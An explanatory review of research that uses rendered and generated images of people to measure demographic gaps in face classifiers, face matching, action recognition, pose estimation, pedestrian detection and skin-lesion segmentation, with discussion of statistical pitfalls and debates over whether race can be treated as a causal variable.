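Short hair was associated with more errors in both groups, but dark-skinned women had more errors at each hair length. Hair length can therefore explain only part of the gap in this classifier's errors.

How large a part depends on how many women in each group had short hair, and the two studies disagree about this. Muthukumar and colleagues put the share at 72% of dark-skinned women and 46% of light-skinned women, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost no light-skinned women had short hair. The figure of 46% also conflicts with the classifier's overall error rate for light-skinned women:

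0.46 × 10% + 0.54 × 0.5% = 4.9%, compared with the reported 1.5%

A share of about 11% would fit both the reported error rate and the description by Balakrishnan and colleagues. If the share of dark-skinned women with short hair were also only 11%, their error rate would be 0.11 × 25% + 0.89 × 8%, or about 10%. On these assumptions, hair length accounts for roughly half the gap.

Muthukumar and colleagues also trained two classifiers on faces cropped so tightly that no hair was visible. One mislabelled 34% of dark-skinned women and 19% of light-skinned women. The better version of the other mislabelled 18% and 2%. A gap can therefore arise without hair. This doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that hair was not the cause of the gap, because a classifier that sees hair may still rely on it.

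The remaining gap probably comes from features that tend to accompany darker skin in these portraits, such as face shape, hair texture or make-up. The matched faces were much more alike in these features because each set came from a single starting point. This may be why the gap between skin tones disappeared among them.

### A test of face matching

Liang and Balakrishnan changed far more than skin colour. With the computer scientist Pietro Perona, who had also worked on the gender study, they tested whether face-matching systems work equally well for people who look White, Black or East Asian. They made their images in four steps:

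1. A public classifier labelled the race and gender of 100,000 generated faces, and the researchers used these labels to find latent directions for each.
2. They moved 1,000 starting faces along these directions to make a man and a woman of each race. One annotator picked 300 sets that looked realistic and matched the intended groups.
3. Software chose the 100 sets whose face shapes differed most, giving 600 intended identities, or 100 for each combination of race and gender.
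4. The researchers varied each identity's head angle, lighting, expression and age, which produced 10,200 images.

They combined these into 48,000 pairs. In 12,000, both images were meant to show the same person, and in the other 36,000 they were meant to show different people of the same race and gender.

Editing can change a face so much that it no longer looks like the same person, so nine annotators rated each pair on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five, and called the pair a match if the average was close enough to "same". Raising or lowering this cut-off did not change the overall pattern.

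The three matching models, all research systems, each made the fewest errors on White men and women. Other results depended on what changed between the two images. When the head turned, one model did much worse on Black women than on other groups, and when age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Results were more even across groups when only the lighting changed. By contrast, *GANDiff FR* (2025), a later test that also changes one factor at a time, names lighting as the most notable source of bias.

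The race labels could have affected these results because they came from a classifier that may itself be biased. The faces it labeled Black may also differ from the others in hairstyle, expression or image quality.

The annotators are another possible source of error. People recognise faces from their own group better than those from other groups, and the researchers could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. If most annotators were unfamiliar with Black faces, they might judge two different Black women to be the same person. The test would then record a false non-match for a model that correctly told the women apart. If the annotators instead judged two images of one woman to show different people, the test would record a false match for a model that correctly matched them. Either mistake would make the model appear least accurate on the group that the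 annotators recognised worst.

The annotators' answers looked similar for all groups, so a large bias of this kind is unlikely. A few unusual faces could also noticeably affect a group's error rate, because the 48,000 pairs come from only 100 intended identities per group.

### Different tasks and different changes

| Study | Task | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muthukumar and colleagues | Gender classification | Brightness of skin in photographs | Small effect |
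| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Gender classification | Skin colour in generated faces | Negligible effect |
| Liang and Balakrishnan | Face matching | Apparent race in generated faces | Fewest errors on White faces |

A gender classifier uses features that distinguish women from men, such as hair and make-up, while a face-matching system has to tell one woman from another. An attribute can matter a lot for one task and little for the other, so *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats the demographic gaps in the two tasks as separate questions.

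*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) examined why face matching works less well for women. Photographs of two different women tended to get higher similarity scores than those of two different men, and photographs of the same woman got lower scores than those of the same man. Both differences remained when the researchers removed pictures in which hair or a hat covered part of the forehead. Using only pictures of women without make-up made it easier to match two pictures of the same woman, but harder to tell different women apart.

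Face detection may be different. In the 2018 test of four commercial detectors, skin tone probably did matter, at least for the one head the researchers rendered.

The studies also differed in what they changed. Muthukumar and colleagues altered only the brightness of the skin, while Liang and Balakrishnan altered whatever made a face look Black or East Asian to a classifier, which could include the shape of the nose, eyes and lips as well as the skin. If a matching model had been trained mostly on White faces, it might be poor at using the features that distinguish one East Asian face from another, and darkening or lightening a White face would not expose that weakness. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the change, a researcher would have to make both kinds of change to the same faces and test the same systems on them.

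Even an exact recolouring can give different results on different pictures. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports a test of programs that rate the visual appeal of images, in which researchers changed skin lightness pixel by pixel. On generated faces, the programs seemed to have a strong preference, with a score of −0.211 on the study's measure. On photographs the score was +0.032, a very weak preference in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute the result on generated faces to how those images were rendered.

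### Can a test change someone's race?

Liang and Balakrishnan present their test as measuring the causal effect of race. Some scholars doubt that this makes sense, because race is not a single attribute that a researcher could change while keeping everything else about a person the same.

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) describes race as a bundle of elements. Examples include skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status (Wasow, 2015, *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*). No experiment can assign the whole bundle. Holding the rest of a person's life constant doesn't solve this problem, because much of it, such as schooling or income, comes after race and may partly result from it.

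Sen and Wasow recommend studying one element of race at a time. Researchers can show people a cue to race and measure their reaction, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. A recoloured face fits this advice well because it tests one element, skin tone. Its result should therefore not be reported as the effect of race as a whole.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Their example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments; it arose overall because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. A causal analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate variables, so it can hold one fixed while changing the other.

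Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the two are not separate, because part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a society is that people expect men to study mathematics. Similarly, they argue, belief in the resurrection is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so it would be a mistake to remove that belief and then look for the effect of Catholicism "on its own". They argue mainly about sex but extend the point to race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann says it is "wrong" to model race as something a researcher could switch while holding the person constant.

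Applied to faces, the objection is that holding hair and make-up constant removes part of what makes someone a woman, or a Black woman, in the eyes of others. Only skin colour and bone structure remain, and few people who worry about discrimination worry about those alone.

Denton and colleagues answered an earlier version of this criticism by pointing out that their test of a smile detector changed visible features, not social groups. A beard may be much more common among men, but having one is not the same as being a man. The result is therefore about beards and smile detection, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what one thinks gender is.

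Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, defends the stronger claim that experiments can sometimes detect racial discrimination without changing anyone's race. In a well-known study, researchers sent employers similar CVs under names that sounded either Black or White. The researchers changed a *signal* of race. Because employers inferred applicants' race from the names, the difference in replies was evidence of discrimination.

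This works if the experimenter controls all the relevant signals, which is easier on paper than in person. Weinberger's example of a failure is a restaging of a 2016 US presidential debate. A man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, using the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton and wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so it is unclear whether a fair test of gender should keep the smile or change it.

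When researchers recolour the skin in a photograph, they can say exactly what changed, as they can when they change the name on a CV. Changing apparent race is more open to debate, because they must decide whether hairstyle and make-up should change with the face. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) proposes making such decisions explicit with a causal model of which attributes depend on which, so that making a person older might also turn their hair grey. In *Gender Slopes* (2020), the software alters facial cues to race or gender but keeps features such as an open mouth fixed. Both approaches let readers see what the tester assumed, but neither settles which attributes belong to a race.

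The objection is therefore weaker against a claim about what causes a classifier's errors than against a judgment about whether it discriminates. Because a classifier responds to pixels, a tester can find out whether darker pixels produce more errors without a theory of race. To conclude that the classifier treats Black people fairly, the tester would also need to say which differences between groups should count.

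### Cause and harm

Errors caused by hair can still fall mostly on one group. If a classifier's errors depend only on hair length, then

gap between two groups = effect of short hair × difference in the share of people with short hair

Suppose short hair adds 15 percentage points to a classifier's error rate for women, and skin tone itself has no effect. In a city where 90% of darker-skinned women and 30% of lighter-skinned women have short hair, the error rate would be 15 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 9 points higher for darker-skinned women. In a city where short hair is equally common in both groups, the same classifier would have equal error rates for the two groups.

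Balakrishnan and colleagues see an advantage in experiments because a tester who knows the effect of each attribute can predict the gap in a new population, if the tester also knows how common each attribute is there. The prediction will be wrong if the effects depend on one another, as the effects of skin tone and hair length did in their study.

The remedy also depends on the cause. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend more photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and of children and possibly older people, rather than more photographs of dark-skinned women.

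Whether a mistake caused by hair counts as racial discrimination depends on the definition of discrimination. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on something that correlates with race is a decision based on race. If discrimination means the direct effect of skin colour, a classifier misled by short hair does not discriminate by race. Someone who follows Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could argue that hairstyles are part of how people understand and treat Black women, so errors that depend on hair are not racially neutral.

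A vendor can see that its product works badly for some users without resolving this dispute. If hair is shown to be the cause, the vendor knows what to repair. But to show that the product works equally well for darker-skinned women, the vendor has to report error rates for them with the hairstyles they actually wear.

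## What have simulated tests found beyond faces?

In pictures of whole people, clothes cover most of the body, and the head is small: a pedestrian 100 pixels tall has a head about 13 pixels high. A change of skin tone therefore alters far less of the image than it would in a portrait. In simulated street scenes, a detector did worse on children than on adults, while skin tone made little difference. In a test of action recognition, skin tone changed some of the answers, but it is unclear whether it made them worse. Skin tone had the clearest effect in medical images, where skin fills the frame.

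### One cartwheel in seven skins

An action-recognition model labels what a person is doing in a short video. Băltărețu and colleagues tested five of these models on the 8,400 rendered clips described earlier, which show 200 movements in seven skin textures. All five had been trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of real videos sorted into 400 actions, and the researchers did not retrain them. BEDLAM let them replay exactly the same movement, such as a cartwheel, in every skin texture, which human actors could not do.

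The researchers first checked whether the models could recognise the actions at all. One camera stood about 1 metre from the person and showed them from the waist up, and the other stood about 6 metres away and showed the whole body. Cartwheels, jogging and yoga were harder to recognise from the closer camera, where the limbs left the picture, but drinking and crying were easier. When the background was an autumn park, one of the three used, the models tended to give a few labels, such as golf, whatever the person was doing.

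For each action, the researchers kept the camera position and background with the best average accuracy, which left 1,400 clips for comparing skins. Two of the models, Slow and X3D, still did little better than random guessing, so the researchers dropped them and continued with MViT, SlowFast and TC-CLIP.

The researchers chose the settings using clips with a single starting skin texture and only then applied the other six. Backgrounds that suited the starting texture were more likely to be chosen, so accuracy on that texture could be slightly too high. This is less of a problem because the study mainly compares labels, not accuracy.

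Its main measure is the *divergence rate*. For two skins s₁ and s₂,

divergence rate = (number of movements that get different labels in s₁ and s₂) / (number of movements)

All three remaining models changed some labels when only the skin changed. TC-CLIP, the most accurate of them, had the highest divergence rate for every pair of skins. In one example, a model labelled a cartwheel correctly when the person had lighter skin but labelled it capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the person had darker skin. In another, the label changed from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball".

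### What a changed label means

A changed label isn't necessarily a worse one. Two models can have the same divergence rate and very different demographic gaps:

| Invented data, 200 movements | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on lighter skin only | 20 | 8 |
| Right on darker skin only | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong on both, with different labels | 0 | 4 |
| Divergence rate | 10% | 10% |
| Gap in error rates | 10 points | 0 points |

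The accuracy gap cannot exceed the divergence rate, because a model that is right on only one of two clips must have given them different labels. A low divergence rate therefore rules out a large gap, but a high one can occur with a large gap, a small gap or none. A paired test of right and wrong answers, like the one described for gender classifiers, could use the same clips to check whether accuracy differs.

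The divergence rate also needs a baseline, because when a model gives two labels almost the same score, a small change anywhere in the picture can reverse their order. Suppose a model changes 12% of its labels when the skin changes. If it also changes 11% when the shirt goes from blue to green, skin has no special importance for it, but if it changes only 2% for the shirt, it probably does use skin. Without this comparison, TC-CLIP's high rate could mean either that it relies on skin more than the other models do or that its answers are less stable.

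The baseline change should affect about as much of the image as the change in skin colour does. In a full-body image, a shirt usually covers more pixels than the face and hands, so changing the colour of a hat or shoes might be a fairer comparison.

The wrong label in the capoeira example fits a stereotype, which the model may have picked up from its training videos, perhaps because most of the people doing capoeira in them had darker skin. But the researchers picked this example from many changed labels, and the one about juggling a football fits no obvious stereotype. A tester could check this explanation by counting how often each model outputs "capoeira" for each skin tone across all the cartwheels and similar movements.

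### Correcting for 21 comparisons

Băltărețu and colleagues also asked whether some pairs of skins produced more changed labels than others. Seven skins make 21 pairs, and this many comparisons will often produce a "significant" result by chance.

A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. Researchers commonly call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If no pair really differs from the others, each comparison still has a 5% chance of passing. For 21 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one passes is

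1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%

With three models there were 63 comparisons, so about three false alarms would be normal. The comparisons are not quite independent, because each skin appears in six of them per model, but false alarms are still a problem.

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Several pairs of skins differed significantly before the correction, but nearly all of these differences were no longer significant after it. The researchers concluded that they had found no significant bias between particular pairs.

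However, the correction hides moderate effects. In the invented gender test from the previous section, 28 faces failed only in the dark version and 12 only in the light version, a split with a p-value of about 0.017. If that test had been one of 21 comparisons, the corrected p-value would be 0.35. The split would have to be at least 30 to 10 to remain significant.

A tester can keep more of the test's statistical power by choosing one question in advance, such as whether accuracy is lower on the darkest skin than on the lightest. That comparison would have been awkward here because the skin textures have category names such as "white" and "african" and don't form a scale from light to dark.

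These comparisons also could not have found bias in a model that relied heavily on skin but changed its labels equally often for every pair, because all 21 rates would be high and none would stand out. Băltărețu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, describing the models as perhaps "generally appearance-sensitive but not selectively biased". They also suggest that their clips may not have been realistic enough to expose a consistent bias.

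### Skin compared with shirts

*Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?* (Kister, Sárándi and colleagues, 2024) provides the kind of baseline that the action-recognition study lacks. It tests *pose estimators*, programs that estimate the 3D positions of a person's joints from one picture. Safety systems in cars and factories can use them to follow what people nearby are doing.

Their toolkit, STAGE, generates its images with a diffusion model instead of rendering them. The model builds each picture from random noise, guided by a body pose and a text prompt. To make a pair, the researchers keep the pose and noise and change one phrase in the prompt, for example from "male" to "female" or from a T-shirt to a parka. The two pictures look much alike apart from the requested change.

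For each picture, the error is the distance between the true and estimated positions of the worst-placed joint. The score is the percentage of degraded poses:

share of pairs in which error (changed image) > error (base image) + 50 mm

Kister and colleagues tested nine versions of seven pose estimators. These are the scores for five of them:

| Pose estimator | Ethnicity, age, gender and similar | Shirt pattern | Type of clothing |
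|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 12.9% | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| BEDLAM-CLIFF | 15.6% | 19.4% | 23.4% |
| NLF-L | 13.5% | 18.8% | 22.6% |
| SMPLer-X-H32 | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| HMR 2.0 | 5.3% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

For all nine, changing the shirt pattern degraded more poses than changing the demographic group did on average. Coats and long jackets had the largest effect, probably because they hide the limbs. The first column is an average, however, and gender affected the estimates more than the other demographic attributes did.

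Even the lowest figures in that column don't necessarily show a demographic effect, because the score counts only the pairs where the result got worse. Suppose a pose estimator fails on a random 10% of images, regardless of who is in them. It will succeed on the base image and fail on the changed one in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs, so it will score 9% even though it treats everyone alike. It will do the reverse in another 9% of pairs, but the score leaves those out.

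The direction of the comparison matters for the same reason. In the gender test, the base images showed men and the changed images showed women, so the score counts poses that were worse for women but not those that were worse for men. Running the test in both directions would show whether women were actually at a disadvantage.

The quality checks may also have hidden some failures. The researchers began with 1,500 poses but used only 660 in the demographic tests, because a pose had to produce acceptable images for every attribute. One check ran another pose estimator, OpenPose, and discarded an image if the estimate was too far from the intended pose. This removes images in which the generator drew the wrong pose, but also correct images whose poses are hard to estimate. If more of those correct images showed women or older people, discarding them would make the gap look smaller.

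BEDLAM-CLIFF had the highest score for demographic changes, although its developers had trained it only on rendered people with a wide range of skin tones. Kister and colleagues take this as a sign that rendered training data may not be enough for good real-world performance. NLF-L made the smallest errors on the base images but was among the most sensitive to every kind of change. TC-CLIP showed a similar pattern in action recognition.

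### Pedestrians in simulated fog

A car's pedestrian detector has to work in weather that photographers rarely capture, and simulators can produce that weather on demand. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, used the driving simulator CARLA to test DETR, a general object detector trained on photographs. A simulated car drove itself around a town and saved an image every five seconds, producing about 1,000 images per run.

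In each run, every pedestrian in town was a copy of the same figure, and the weather stayed the same. This made it possible to compare false alarms between groups. In a town with a mixed crowd, a false alarm can't be assigned to a group, because the detector has reported a person where there is none. When every pedestrian is a copy of one woman, all false alarms in that run are counted against her group.

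The main score was *average recall*, the share of pedestrians that the detector found. A detection counted only if the detector's box overlapped the true box closely enough, as measured by

overlap = area shared by both boxes / area covered by either box

The researchers averaged the results over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. The largest gaps in recall, in percentage points, were:

| Fog | Between male and female figures | Between body sizes |
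|---|---|---|
| None | 4.71 | 9.45 |
| 25% | 2.73 | 7.85 |
| 50% | 2.42 | 5.14 |
| 75% | 1.43 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 2.27 | 4.95 |

The detector consistently did worst on small figures, which represented children. Pathiraja and colleagues saw little effect of gender or skin tone.

The gender column overstates the typical gap. There were three male and three female figures, and the column appears to give the largest difference among the nine male–female pairs. The smallest difference in clear weather was 0.02 points. The largest of nine differences would be above zero even if gender had no effect.

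Some of the gap for children may come from the scoring. If a box 10 pixels wide is 2 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 8/12 = 0.67. The same error with a box 40 pixels wide gives 38/42 = 0.90. At a required overlap of 0.75, the detector would get no credit for the narrow box, although it had found the child.

The gaps generally shrank as the fog thickened, but this doesn't mean fog makes a detector fairer. Suppose a detector finds 60% of adults and 50% of children on a clear day, and 12% and 6% in thick fog. The gap falls from 10 points to 6, but adults are 1.2 times as likely as children to be found on the clear day and twice as likely in the fog.

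### Why clothed figures say little about skin

Almost all the figures in CARLA are fully clothed, with only the face and hands showing, so changing the skin tone altered a very small part of each image, especially when the figure was far away. The result applies to someone in a coat and long trousers, but a person in shorts and a T-shirt shows several times as much skin. If a detector does have trouble separating dark skin from a dark background, a test using figures with bare arms and legs on a dim street would be more likely to show it.

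The CARLA tests couldn't examine dim light properly. Increasing the cloud cover darkened the sky but brightened the scene overall, so the researchers considered the cloud setting of limited use. They also had only one figure for each skin tone, because CARLA offered 50 pedestrians and no easy way to alter them. They chose figures with similar clothes, but differences in hair, build or other details could have offset or imitated an effect of skin tone.

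Pathiraja and colleagues looked at *attention maps*, which indicate the parts of an image that most influenced the detector, and found that the maps seemed to cover the whole person. They suggest that DETR may respond to the overall figure more than to patches of skin. This would explain why skin tone had only a small effect, but so would how little skin was visible. Rendering the same figure in short and long sleeves would help to tell which explanation is right.

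The researchers had turned to simulation partly because their tests on photographs gave contradictory results. When they tested DETR on FACET, a collection of 32,000 photographs with skin-tone labels, DETR found lighter-skinned people more often. When they kept only the photographs in which everyone labelled had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker-skinned people by most measures.

They attribute the reversal to the mix of people in a scene, but the filter may have caused it. Darker skin tones were rarer in FACET, so a group photograph that included a darker-skinned person usually included a lighter-skinned person too, and the filter removed it. A larger share of the remaining pictures of darker-skinned people may have shown them alone, and people are easier to detect when they are alone.

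### The same question on real streets

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight other detectors on 8,311 images from cameras on real cars. Annotators labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as adults or children, and one of the collections already had labels for lighter and darker skin. Averaged over the eight detectors, the shares of pedestrians missed were:

| Groups | Miss rates | Gap |
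|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% and 23.8% | 20.1 points |
| Female and male | 21.5% and 20.3% | 1.2 points |
| Lighter and darker skin | 30.2% and 29.7% | 0.4 points |

Li and colleagues found the same pattern as in CARLA, with a large gap for children and small ones for gender and skin tone. All eight detectors did significantly worse on children. The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable with those in CARLA, because Li and colleagues accepted any overlap above 0.5 and used different detectors.

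The average for skin tone combines two opposite results. Four general detectors, which can also find cars and traffic lights, had an average miss rate 2.5 points higher for lighter-skinned people, and the difference was significant for three of them. The other four, specialised pedestrian detectors, had an average miss rate 1.6 points higher for darker-skinned people, but none of these differences was significant. *Predictive inequity in object detection* (2019) had reported that general detectors did better on lighter-skinned pedestrians, so even the direction of the gap seems to depend on the detectors and how they are tested.

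Li and colleagues think children are harder to detect because they are smaller in the image, and the CARLA study by Pathiraja and colleagues gives this some support. When people were close to the car, the detector was about as confident about small bodies as large ones. However, the study judged closeness by the size of the bounding box, so it may have compared nearby children with adults who were further away. If the gap disappears in that comparison, it is probably due to size in the image. But a driver needs to see children and adults at the same distance, where children are at a disadvantage whatever the reason.

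The photographs also showed a gender difference at night, which the simulation had not tested. In daylight, the detectors' miss rates for male and female pedestrians were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. At night, the miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for female pedestrians, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The photographs can't show why. The women might have worn darker clothes, walked on darker streets or been further from the car. In a simulation, researchers could dress male and female figures in the same coats and place them under the same street lamps.

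Li and colleagues found so few foggy images that they left fog out of their analysis. They also point out that fog would hide the features annotators need to judge age, gender and skin tone. A simulator avoids this labeling problem because the tester already knows these attributes for each figure.

### Ten skin tones in 13 kinds of weather

*RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025) also used CARLA, in this case to evaluate a method of training detectors. The researchers made 7,800 test images, 20 for each combination of three towns, ten Monk skin tones and 13 weather conditions. They assigned the skin tones by looking at CARLA's ready-made pedestrians, so figures with different tones could also differ in clothes and build.

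Before the test, the researchers trained the detectors further on 6,000 clear-weather images from CARLA, with equal numbers for each skin tone. Because this training used the same simulator as the test, the results provide little evidence about how a finished detector trained only on photographs would behave.

The fairness score combines a ratio with a difference. If *high* and *low* are the detection rates for the skin tones on which the detector does best and worst, then

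score = ½ × [(1 − low/high) + (high − low)]

A score of 0 means equal rates. With the researchers' own training method, the score was 0.24 in clear weather, 0.25 in the heaviest rain, 0.28 under full cloud and 0.50 in the thickest fog. The other methods also did worse in fog. Pathiraja and colleagues found smaller gaps as fog increased, which seems to contradict this result, but they measured a simple difference. This score uses a ratio, which can get worse while the difference shrinks, as in the example of the adults and children.

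Chance could also explain much of the score. Each skin tone appears in only 60 images per weather condition, usually with one pedestrian in each. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 50% for every skin tone. With ten samples of 60, the best and worst measured rates will typically be about 20 points apart, for example 60% and 40%:

½ × [(1 − 0.40/0.60) + (0.60 − 0.40)] = 0.27

A detector with no demographic gap would thus get about the score that Wasif and colleagues report for clear weather. If fog lowers the true rate to 20% for everyone, the best and worst rates might be 28% and 12%, and the score would rise to 0.37. The reported 0.50 is higher, so fog may have had an unequal effect, but part of the increase would have occurred even if fog affected everyone equally. The researchers averaged over three training runs, which doesn't remove this kind of error if all three used the same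 test images.

### Skin lesions

In *S-SYNTH*, a dermatology study, Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2024) rendered close-ups of skin to test a program that outlines moles and other lesions. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

Their software builds a small block of skin from layers of tissue, adds blood vessels and hair, and grows a lesion in it cell by cell. To darken the skin, they increase the *melanosome fraction*, the share of the outer layer taken up by grains of pigment. The renderer then calculates how light of each wavelength scatters through the layers.

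The program under test was DermoSegDiff, which the researchers trained on real photographs from two public collections. They scored its outlines with the *Dice coefficient*:

Dice = 2 × area shared by both outlines / (area of the program's outline + area of the true outline)

The true outline of the lesion comes from the 3D model. If the lesion covers 100 pixels and the program marks 80, of which 70 are correct, the score is (2 × 70)/(100 + 80) = 0.78. A perfect outline scores 1.

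The test used 19,965 images, including 9,075 in which the melanosome fraction varied. Scores fell as the skin became darker and as the amount of blood in it increased. They were also lower for irregular lesions than for regular ones, and slightly lower when the image included hair.

Kim and colleagues then grouped real and rendered images by individual typology angle, the measure of skin colour introduced earlier. The program scored lower on rendered images overall, but it did better on lighter skin in both kinds of image. Rounder lesions were also easier to outline in both.

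The lower scores on darker skin have at least two possible causes. Public image collections contain mostly light skin, so the program had few examples of dark skin to learn from. A brown lesion also stands out less against brown skin, which could make the task harder for any program, even one trained on balanced data. Adding rendered images to the training set improved performance on darker skin, which suggests that the shortage of examples was at least part of the problem.

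Each experiment trained only one model, so it's unknown how much the results would vary between training runs. The rendered lesions also don't represent any particular disease. The test therefore shows where the program had trouble finding the edge of a lesion, but not whether it would miss more melanomas on dark skin.

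## Do gaps found in simulation hold for real people?

A simulated test measures errors on simulated people. Before applying the result to real people, a tester needs to know whether the classifier works on simulated images at all, whether it ranks groups in the same order as on photographs, and whether the gaps are the same size. The answers can differ, as in this invented test of a face detector:

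| Invented data | Photographs | Rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin, faces missed | 2% | 10% |
| Darker skin, faces missed | 4% | 30% |
| Gap | 2 points | 20 points |

The detector finds most of the rendered faces. It does worse on darker skin in both columns, but the gap is ten times as large in the rendered images. Poor rendering of dark skin could explain this. For example, the software might make dark faces look flat, so that the detector can't pick out the nose and eyes.

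Some of the increase could occur without any such fault, because the gap would grow even if rendering multiplied the odds of a miss by the same factor for everyone. For lighter skin, the odds rise from 2/98 to 10/90, a factor of 5.4. The same factor would raise the miss rate for darker skin from 4% to about 18%, widening the gap from 2 points to 8. This effect would not explain the other 12 points.

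To find the cause of the gap, the tester could scan volunteers, photograph them in a real room, and render their scans in a copy of that room with the same camera, lamps and head angles. If the detector misses about 10% of the lighter-skinned and 30% of the darker-skinned volunteers in the photographs, as in the simulation, the rendering was sound and faces were harder to detect in that room. If it misses 10% and 12% in the photographs, the rendering of dark skin caused most of the gap.

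A large gap found in simulation can be checked with far fewer real people than a small one. With one photograph each of about 60 volunteers per group, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 10% against 30%. Confirming the original gap of 2% against 4% would take about 1,100 volunteers per group.

### Accuracy on simulated images

A classifier that does no better than chance on simulated images will perform equally badly for everyone, which can look like equal treatment. The action-recognition researchers therefore dropped two of their five models before comparing results across skins.

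Wei and colleagues did a similar check before using FairFace to classify generated portraits. They had the same eight generators make 100 faces for each combination of gender, race and age group, with the group named in the prompt. They found FairFace's results on these faces consistent with its reported accuracy of 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. This kind of check can make a classifier look worse than it is if a generator ignores its prompt.

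How closely rendered faces can stand in for photographs also depends on the photographs. Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018), in *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition*, trained one copy of a face-matching network on a million rendered images of 20,000 invented people, and another on about 455,000 photographs. They then tested both copies on photographs:

| Test photographs | Trained on rendered faces | Trained on photographs | Difference |
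|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-PIE, taken in a studio | 88.9% | 91.2% | 2.3 points |
| LFW, everyday pictures | 80.1% | 94.1% | 14.0 points |
| IJB-A, harder everyday pictures | 62.5% | 86.8% | 24.3 points |

The first two rows give accuracy. The third gives the share of same-person pairs that the network accepted when it also accepted 10% of different-person pairs.

In one study, rendered faces were almost as useful as photographs for training classifiers to match studio portraits, but much less useful for everyday pictures. The rendered faces came from a morphable model built from 200 scans and lacked beards, objects in front of the face, the inside of the mouth and detailed skin texture. A simulated test may likewise predict results better for a passport gate than for a street camera. The study can't establish this, because it used the rendered faces only for training and did not test a finished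 classifier on them. It also did not compare demographic groups.

### Do the same patterns appear in photographs?

The same research group had already repeated two experiments on rendered faces with photographs. In *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2017) trained two networks on images of 30 invented people whose heads faced straight ahead or 45 degrees to either side. VGG-16 then recognised these people at every angle in between, but AlexNet made more errors at the angles it had not seen. The researchers found nearly the same pattern when they trained the networks on photographs of 30 real people.

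The researchers also found that AlexNet could learn faces lit from one side and recognise them when lit from the other, in both renderings and photographs. They described the comparison as a proof of concept, not as evidence that all their findings would carry over. It involved head angle and lighting, not demographic groups, and they tested each network on the same kind of image it had learned from.

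The study of skin lesions by Kim and colleagues comes closer to a demographic comparison. In both real and rendered images, their program did worse on darker skin and on lesions that filled more of the picture. The rendered images therefore showed the skin-tone gap in the right direction, although the program scored lower on them overall than on photographs. The real images were not matched, so the lesions on darker skin may have differed in other ways, and the agreement could be partly a coincidence.

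The broadest direct comparison covers face matching. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 models on 12 sets of generated faces and seven standard sets of photographs. They checked whether the models that did best on photographs also did best on generated faces, using *Spearman's rank correlation*:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

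Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over four measures of error and the seven sets of photographs, the results for six of the generated sets were:

| Generated set | Rank correlation with photographs |
|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 |
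| Vec2Face | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 0.77 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 |

MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed with the photographs about as well as the sets of photographs agreed with one another. The two sets that did worst had been designed for testing, whereas the others were mainly training sets. *SIG* (2024) introduced ControlFace10k, a demographically balanced set of 3,336 invented people, and described it as an effective evaluation tool. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that matching models scored many of its different people as too similar, so it was not a valid test despite having equal numbers in each group.

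Resembling real photographs also did not ensure that a simulated set ranked the models accurately. CemiFace was closer to the real sets than Vec2Face was, by a standard measure of statistical distance, but it ranked the models less accurately.

Even the best sets did not reproduce the size of the errors. Accuracy on MorphFace differed from accuracy on photographs by an average of 3 percentage points. With the threshold set so that one in 1,000 different-person pairs passed, the false non-match rates differed by an average of 12 points. A difference that large could easily hide a demographic gap or create a false one unless it was the same for every group.

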